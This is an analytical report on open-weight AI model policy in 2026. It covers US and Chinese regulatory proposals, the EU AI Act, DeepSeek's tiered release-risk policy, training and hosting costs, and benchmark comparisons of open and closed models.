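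On 24 July a group of companies answered with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Reported signatory counts vary widely because companies kept joining. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* counted 25 on the first day, PPC Land gives 77 for 27 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August. A later edition lists about 270. OpenAI and Google joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

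The later edition of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), contains the full argument and never mentions China. The signatories say that open weights let a business keep control of its data, avoid dependence on one supplier and use a cheaper model when it doesn't need a frontier one. They add that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They concede that a developer cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

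Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that banning US businesses from using them would address neither of the dangers that worry him most. One is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. A secret model would serve the Chinese army as well as a published one, whether or not American companies used the published one. The other is that somebody will use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack, but the attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business.

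Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim about defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' argument comes mainly from software, where defenders can repair a flaw within days of finding it, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

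### What the government did

The administration's chief of staff, Treasury secretary and Commerce secretary had debated using sanctions and trade bans against open models but decided that summer to hold off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times.

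In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under its terms, the framework cannot be read as restricting open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The framework did not settle what to do about Chinese models, and officials could still use the tools they had considered in 2025.

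Congress has worked on narrower measures. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by his office, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models, publish assessments of the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", and compare the two groups of models on cost and performance. The bill would not stop American companies from using K3. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the bill a double standard. The bill appears not to have advanced since September, and it will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

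*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two other proposals, which would restrict government use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar rule on the Defense Department. The section covers models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, and "derivative" models made from them by methods such as fine-tuning or distillation. By mid-October neither proposal was law, and the government had not banned any Chinese open-weight model from the general commercial market.

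In November attention moved from models to chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the scandal strengthened support in both parties for adding chip controls to the defence bill. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress that month, have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip sales.

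### Who would profit

David Sacks, an investor and outside adviser to the White House, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He has accused Anthropic in particular of "regulatory capture", which Fortune (2026) explains as using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Axios did not name the labs, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei's denial.

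Anthropic would still benefit from the measures that Amodei does support. With fewer chips and less distillation, Moonshot and Z.ai would probably build weaker competitors to Claude. Mandatory tests would apply to all developers but would burden open ones more. If a closed model fails a test of hacking ability, its developer can add filters and release it anyway. An open developer would have to change the weights or keep them private, so for some models a test could amount to a ban on publication. Amodei argues for using tests to determine whether open models carry more risk, and points to research on making them safer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his cybersecurity concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

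People who don't sell models have made a similar case. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but says the letter's supporters went too far the other way. It argues that open developers, like closed ones, should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of their products.

Nvidia sells processors to organisations that run their own models, and it has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. It also wants to sell chips to China, and in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let it sell its H200 processors to approved customers there. By May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Amodei's first measure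 would end this business. Nvidia and Anthropic therefore disagree about chips as well as weights, and on both questions each company favours the policy that would earn it more.

Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta, one of the 25, began charging for Muse Spark 1.1 that month. Many signatories host open models or build products on them. The letter commits OpenAI and Google to nothing, though their support might seem more convincing than that of other signatories because free competitors threaten their main AI business. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asks whether their support is genuine.

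Critics of open weights also worry about who will pay for frontier research, as OpenAI's Dean Ball did when he warned of "AI communism". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free substitutes are no threat if customers still want to pay for frontier models, and that if customers switch, those models were not worth their price. This argument holds for independently developed substitutes but is weaker for one distilled from the original, because customers may then value the research highly and still pay someone who did not fund it. Its strength here therefore depends partly on how much of K3's ability came from distillation, which outsiders can't measure.

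### What a ban could reach

Putting a developer on the Entity List would do little to stop people from downloading its models, because the list mainly restricts exports to the organisations on it. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, but Hugging Face could still run its GLM-5.2 model on Hugging Face's own servers in July 2026. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy American chips, and it may deter cautious companies from using its models. Rules on foreign technology in American supply chains are more direct. The department used them in 2024 to stop the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, though existing users could keep using it.

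A ban on hosting would probably have the most effect on K3, since most of its users rent it from companies that are easy to identify. The government could also prohibit the agreements that Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to sign. Users could still use hosts in other countries, but they would have to send their data abroad. A hosting ban would have much less effect on small Qwen models, which run on a laptop.

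A ban on commercial use would be harder to enforce than procurement rules, because a customer usually can't tell which model a product contains, while the government can demand this information from its suppliers. The Senate's clause on derivatives would probably cover INTELLECT-3, which Prime Intellect built on Z.ai's weights, and the Hermes model that Nous built on Qwen. It would probably not cover K2 Horizon, whose developers borrowed design ideas from Chinese models but trained their own weights. A company that sells to both the government and private customers might drop Chinese models for all of them.

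The government could also order American websites to remove the files, but copies would remain on foreign sites, and users could share them through BitTorrent, as they did with LLaMA. Banning downloads would mean policing private computers. Tom's Hardware concludes that open weights could make an outright US ban nearly impossible to enforce.

Export controls have the same weakness when the government wants to keep American weights from foreigners. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it could enforce the order because Anthropic controlled every copy. It could have forbidden a developer to publish weights, but after publication it would have had no single company to order.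 According to one article in Just Security, controls on open models are likely to be porous. According to another, shutting down American open-weight development would lead more of the world to build on Chinese models.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right points. Chips are the clearest example, since a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* that the Commerce Department limited remote access to advanced chips on 16 November and began requiring licences to send them to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. These rules may slow Moonshot's next model, but they can't undo K3's release.

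### Whether weights are speech

A ban on publishing weights would also raise a question under the First Amendment, which protects speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that block publication in advance. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that there is no such general right because weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of human expression and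 have a strong claim to count as speech themselves. If so, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between these. It doubts that a chatbot's answers are communication between people but accepts that some AI laws could violate the amendment.

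Rozenshtein's view seems stronger for the weights alone, but a ban on Chinese models would raise further issues. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, has no First Amendment rights. But Americans who wanted to obtain or republish K3 could sue, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that hindered people from receiving foreign political mail. In January 2025 the court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, largely because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reason would not apply to someone running K3 on a private server, since no data goes to China. The government would need another justification, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to attackers. Rules on paid hosting or the government's own purchases would be easier to defend in court than rules on publication.

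### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act already covers open-weight models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Most must also prepare technical documents for regulators and companies that build on the model.

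Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare those documents. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain size. DeepSeek's MIT licence should therefore qualify, but K3's and Muse Spark Open's probably don't.

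The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though a developer can contest the presumption. DeepSeek-V3 and K2 Horizon are below this threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much compute as the threshold. At six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would exceed it after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Meta used nearly that many for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so K3 is probably above the threshold.

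Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These rules are close to Amodei's proposal to test capable models, whether open or closed. But some of them don't suit open weights. Protecting a model against theft serves no purpose when its weights are public, and a developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's server. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but neither it nor the American government can retrieve the copies.

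People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they change it substantially. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, and the duties then cover only the modification. Nous used about 1/280 of Llama 3.1 405B's computation to make its largest Hermes model, and removing refusals usually takes even less computation. A person can therefore undo much of the safety training that the Act required of the original developer without taking on the same duties.

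## China's draft export rules and DeepSeek's conditions for release

While officials in Washington debated whether Americans should use Chinese open-weight models, officials in Beijing were considering whether Chinese companies should keep publishing them. Beijing's decision may matter more to users, because stopping the release of weights abroad would affect users in every country. A customer who loses access to Claude can turn to GLM or Kimi only as long as Z.ai and Moonshot keep releasing new versions.

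*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted in August that observers had expected such a decision ever since DeepSeek published R1, but open releases had continued. This was still true in December, though by then the government had proposed licences for the largest models and several developers had begun to hold something back.

### From the July talks to the October draft

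In July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce discussed tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to UDN's *陸將嚴控AI技術出口 研議限制模型訓練關鍵數據轉移至海外*, which relays a Financial Times report, officials wanted to stop foreign users from downloading model weights but still let them use the models through the cloud. Some companies objected that strict controls could slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, which relays Reuters, adds that the rules might apply only to future models.

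The draft that followed on 16 October was milder. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts 6 AI technologies whose export the draft would prohibit and 17 whose export it would restrict.

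The prohibited group includes AI tools for carrying out cyberattacks, generating malicious code and disguising that code by changing its form. It also covers agents designed for certain highly sensitive uses, and large models trained on "core data", the most protected category in Chinese data law. The restricted group, which needs a licence, includes AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities, capable agents in general and the core technology of the most advanced large models.

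According to ChinaTalk, "core technology" includes not only the weights but also important checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods for training it and running it faster. K2 Horizon's developers borrowed designs from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so limits on publishing such methods could eventually hold back fully open models too.

### The three thresholds

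A large model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- its ability is at a "global leading level", which a note in the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The first figure is ten times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. It also appeared in a 2023 executive order by President Biden and in a California law. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by October, a fifth of the threshold. The limit on parameters is much easier to reach with a mixture-of-experts design.

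News reports disagree about whether the restriction covers only models trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says it does, and that these models must also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. On this reading, a very large model trained without such data would need no licence.

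The lawyers at Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe important data as a separate item in the draft, with its own exceptions. A model is exempt from that item if the data were lawfully available to the public. It is also exempt if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing the data. The lawyers add that these exceptions don't exempt a model from the rules on core technology. That warning would make little sense if the draft covered only models that involve both important data and core technology. ChinaTalk, which quotes the Chinese wording, also treats the three thresholds as alternatives, so the Bloomberg version is probably a mistake.

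Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is enough by itself to put it over the threshold, but its training computation is almost certainly below the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. At six operations per active parameter per token, K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would reach that limit only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max also has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI.

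GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is well under the size limit, and no Chinese model had reached the computation limit. Whether it needs a licence would therefore depend on the much vaguer top-ten rule. The draft names no official ranking. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, and it counts specialised skills, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency as well as overall performance. GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models on general tests, but it could still need a licence if it is one of the ten most used models in the world. Unlike parameter count, which a developer can check before training begins, a model's ranking may change after a rival's release.

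Developers could also avoid the size limit by building models with just under 2 trillion parameters. Alibaba seems unlikely to do this with its largest models, since it said in September that it planned to build some with 5 to 10 trillion.

### What needs a licence and what does not

A model above a threshold may be allowed to leave China, depending on how it reaches foreign users. The ministry explained this in answers to reporters, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The table shows the proposed treatment of restricted technology.

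| Way of reaching users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Technology already public, through open release or academic papers | No control |
| Use through an API (a connection for other software), app, website or hosted software | No control |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No control |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
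| Other local installation abroad | Licence |

K3 and GLM-5.3 are already public, so the draft would not affect their existing weights, but it would affect their successors. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

The ministry promises to approve an open release almost as soon as the developer files the form. If officials keep that promise, publishing a restricted model openly would be easier than licensing its weights privately to one foreign company. Selling access to the model from China would be easier still, because it would require no licence.

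The promise is hard to rely on before anyone has seen the procedure. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the South China Morning Post that the promise's practical meaning was unclear (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). He also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. Even an automatic licence requires a developer to tell the government before publishing, and gives officials a procedure they could later make slower or stricter.

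An automatic licence wouldn't cover a prohibited technology. The lawyers' account suggests the prohibitions are aimed at tools for attacking critical infrastructure, military systems and central government networks. A general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking may fall outside them, but a developer can't be sure, so a model with weaker offensive skills carries less legal risk.

### Registration before the final rules

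The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports already under way. According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), the company must name itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export.

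Open release fits this form awkwardly, because a developer that posts weights on a public website doesn't know who will download them. The form has a space for exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open release. Companies must decide for themselves whether they need to register.

At least two developers registered quickly. On 22 October a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government had an interest in publicising a smooth start, but the announcement indicates that registration hadn't stopped open releases. It is weaker evidence about the future licences, because a licence can be refused, while registration only collects information.

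The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to treat its exemptions as law. The licence requirements and prohibitions were therefore still proposals, but the duty to register was already binding.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot hold something back

Some developers restricted their models before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba had introduced the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Users could download and adapt earlier Qwen models but not the full version of this one.

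The draft would have allowed Alibaba to publish with an automatic licence, so it doesn't fully explain this decision. Alibaba may have wanted to avoid the uncertainty, or to sell access to its best model, as Meta had decided to do with Muse Spark in April. It still released a smaller model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December beside news that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active. Google has much the same policy, releasing small Gemma models and keeping its flagship, Gemini, closed.

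Tencent instead reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that month that models would become skilled enough in cybersecurity, and soon in biology, to do real harm. The security firm CrowdStrike had already said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

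It is unclear how much ability Tencent and Moonshot removed. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive material out of the training data was a good compromise between cost and effect but couldn't eliminate the risk. A model that keeps its general programming skill may also relearn some of what its developer removed.

Z.ai avoided this trade-off in August. Before it published GLM-5.3, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The warnings gave the organisations some time to repair known flaws, and Z.ai didn't have to weaken the model, but they did not address flaws that people would later find with GLM-5.3.

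Ding and Anderson present the cuts as a response to the export draft. The timing fits for Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, though large developers had already learned in the July talks what the government was considering. Z.ai's review came two months before the draft, so fear of the new prohibitions can't fully explain the cuts.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which sets conditions for the company's own releases. It covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will assess each model separately in each area. A model's general ranking isn't enough to judge its risk, since a model can be mediocre overall and still be very good at finding software flaws.

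In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the policy's conditions for the three levels:

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, tests without guardrails and explicit approval; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
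| L3 | Equal to or above the global frontier | No publication unless red-line analysis shows, and internal records document, a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The analysis covers how much risk would remain after the company's safety measures and how far that risk is from the red line. If the margin at L3 is too small, DeepSeek can delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

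Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval for DeepSeek's website or API doesn't cover publishing the weights. DeepSeek could decide that a model was safe behind its own service's filters but too dangerous to release for download. Customers could then use the model only by sending their data to DeepSeek, which many of them had adopted its open weights to avoid.

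If a model is intended for download, DeepSeek must also test it without the protections of its service. If testers only switch off the external filters and don't retrain the model as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, they will miss some of what an attacker could do with the weights.

The policy doesn't close any existing model, and DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. But DeepSeek might now withhold its strongest models, which qualifies an earlier promise. Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) cites remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng at an investor meeting in July, five months earlier, in which he called open source an unshakeable principle that applied even to the strongest models.

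### How a model moves between levels

The cyber tests that British and American government institutes ran in July can illustrate the policy. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. This example assumes that these are still the best open-weight and closed results, and that DeepSeek based its cyber assessment on this test alone.

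A new DeepSeek model that reached step 14 would be at L1, and this risk area would not prevent DeepSeek from publishing it. A model that reached step 22 would be at L2, because it would beat K3 but not the best American models. DeepSeek would have to analyse its risks, test it without guardrails and approve the release. A model that reached step 29 would be at L3. DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private unless it could document a sufficient safety margin, even if the model did poorly in the other three areas.

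These levels can change while the model stays the same. If Moonshot published a model that reached step 24, DeepSeek's step-22 model would fall from L2 to L1. If an American company introduced one that reached step 31, DeepSeek's step-29 model would fall from L3 to L2. DeepSeek could also withhold a model at L3 and might be able to publish it a year later, once closed models had moved ahead.

Judging risk this way makes sense when attackers can already download a better model, because publishing a weaker one gives them little that is new. The comparison with closed models is harder to justify on these grounds, because most attackers can't use a closed model without its filters. An open-weight model slightly below the closed frontier might give them far more than they had before, though DeepSeek would still have to analyse it at L2.

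The weakness is at L1, where DeepSeek needs no red-line analysis. If a careless rival published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could then release one almost as dangerous without violating its policy. Wallace and colleagues had warned about this problem in their study of gpt-oss.

DeepSeek can release models most easily while they trail the best closed ones, so the policy is strictest on the models most needed by users who want an open equivalent. DeepSeek could still release the weights of a model that matched the frontier in writing or mathematics, provided it was weaker in the four risk areas. A model that matched the frontier in programming would be less likely to meet that condition, because it would probably be good at hacking too.

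The policy may have little effect on DeepSeek's next release. In September, V4.1 Flash ranked behind GLM-5.3 on a general index, so a modestly better model could still be weaker than the best open-weight model in each risk area. The stricter rules would matter if DeepSeek again had the leading open-weight model, as it did with R1.

### DeepSeek judges itself

DeepSeek set up an ethics committee to supervise the policy. The committee will have at least seven members, who may include outside experts, and DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. The company therefore chooses the tests, assigns the level and decides whether the safety margin is large enough.

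That last decision depends heavily on judgement. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on the views of safety experts and on a still-developing international discussion, as quoted in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Two careful people could disagree about the margin after seeing the same test results. Because the required record is internal, outsiders may be unable to tell which of them was right, or whether DeepSeek withheld a model for safety or to sell access to it.

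Even finding the frontier may be difficult. DeepSeek can't easily test the best American models itself, so it will often have to rely on results that its competitors or government institutes publish, as it did with o1. If those results are missing or come from different tests, DeepSeek could accidentally assign a model to the wrong level.

The policy is still an improvement on common practice in China. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found in October that nine leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31. DeepSeek has publicly described what it should do before a release, so critics can at least ask whether it did. They can't compel an answer, and the ministry's draft wouldn't help them, because its thresholds for large models are based on size, computation and rank rather than on how well a developer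 has tested for danger.

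## Cost, motive and distance from the frontier compared

DeepSeek's conditions for release matter only if the company can afford to build a model near the frontier. Renting processors for the final training run costs less than many people assume, but it is only a small part of what a developer has to spend.

### Training costs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) to train, according to ChinaTalk. An Nvidia H100 processor performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so training one of these models would take about 13.9 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $28 million. The table applies the same method to other models. The figure for Inkling, the first model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, uses the 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens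 given in *Inkling* (2026).

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | H100 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.27 million | $0.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Inkling (2026) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 million | $15 million |
| Largest Chinese models (2026) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 13.9 million | $28 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 26 million | $53 million |
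| Grok 4 (closed, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $694 million |

Meta and DeepSeek each reported about a sixth more processor-hours than this method gives, so the assumed speed is slightly too high. The estimate for Grok 4 is much less certain, but a frontier run probably costs at least ten times as much as any open-weight run in the table.

The method also misses most of the cost of some newer models. Reflection AI, a New York start-up, trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23 billion active parameters. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as DeepSeek-V3, which suggests a cost of under $5 million. But *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors for almost four weeks of general training, then 10,500 for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model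 attempts tasks and learns from its graded results. The two stages took about 11 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $45 million at an assumed $4 an hour. Reinforcement learning accounts for more than 60% of that. When DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, the extra training added only about 5% to V3's cost.

Even at $45 million, Beam's training run is a small part of Reflection's budget. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that the company has raised about $4.7 billion and signed contracts worth more than $7 billion for processors until 2029. Those contracts exceed what Reflection has raised so far and are worth over 150 times the cost of the training run. Reflection needs the rest of that computing power for experiments and later models.

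### The cost of running a model

Users of published weights pay the running costs themselves. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory and Muse Spark Open's 816 billion need 408 gigabytes. At eight bits, both need twice as much.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts K3's four-bit file at about 1.56 terabytes, and a host also needs memory for the text accumulated in each customer's session. vLLM, a program many hosts use to serve models, requires at least eight GB300 processors for K3. At $4 an hour each, they would cost about $280,000 a year. Mozilla's report on open models lists a configuration with 64 or more processors. K3 therefore suits cloud companies and large businesses. Muse Spark Open fits on one recent eight-processor server, which a medium-sized company could buy or rent.

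Private hosting also saves money only if the machines are busy. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and needs at least four GB300s in its four-bit version, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. At the same rent, four GB300s cost $384 a day. Amazon charges $3 per million output tokens on its own cloud service, so $384 would buy 128 million output tokens, or fewer after paying for input. A company that needs fewer tokens a day than that would save money by renting access, though it might have another reason to keep its data in-house.

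### How far behind the best open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher and author Raschka measured the capability lag with a version of Artificial Analysis' index designed for comparing models over several years. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. He found a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026.

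The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A customer who had stayed with the original K3 would have been more than six months behind when K3.1 Pro came out, so an open model looks closest to the frontier when its lag is measured at release.

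Most other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's general estimate for 2026 is about four months. Mozilla arrived at 4.4 months using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate. *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent désormais plus que 4,4 mois* quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, who says that if the best open model can handle a seven-hour job, the best closed one can handle a twelve-hour job. Mozilla found that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, going from seven hours to twelve takes about 0.78 doublings, or roughly 4.3 months.

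The lag is longest in cybersecurity. The Manhattan Institute reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive skills before releasing it, so the model's progress on general tests may do little to close this gap.

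Forecasts that open models will soon catch up have a poor record. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index in a straight line to zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of three months. Dborin had already doubted his own forecast, because the lag averaged over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent catching up had come from programming tests. Extrapolating from Mozilla's data would risk the same mistake. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, and if the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would draw level in about ten months.

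### Why the estimates disagree

The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show how much the answer depends on the test. Amazon measured some itself and took others from public leaderboards.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | Fable 5.2, 75.2 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 89.0 | Opus 5.5, 90.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 |
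| FrontierSWE v2 (hard programming) | Ergo, 31.5 | Fable 5.2, 69.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | Fable 5.2, 70.2 |
| Amazon's private programming tasks | Ergo, 65.4 | Opus 5.5, 85.3 |
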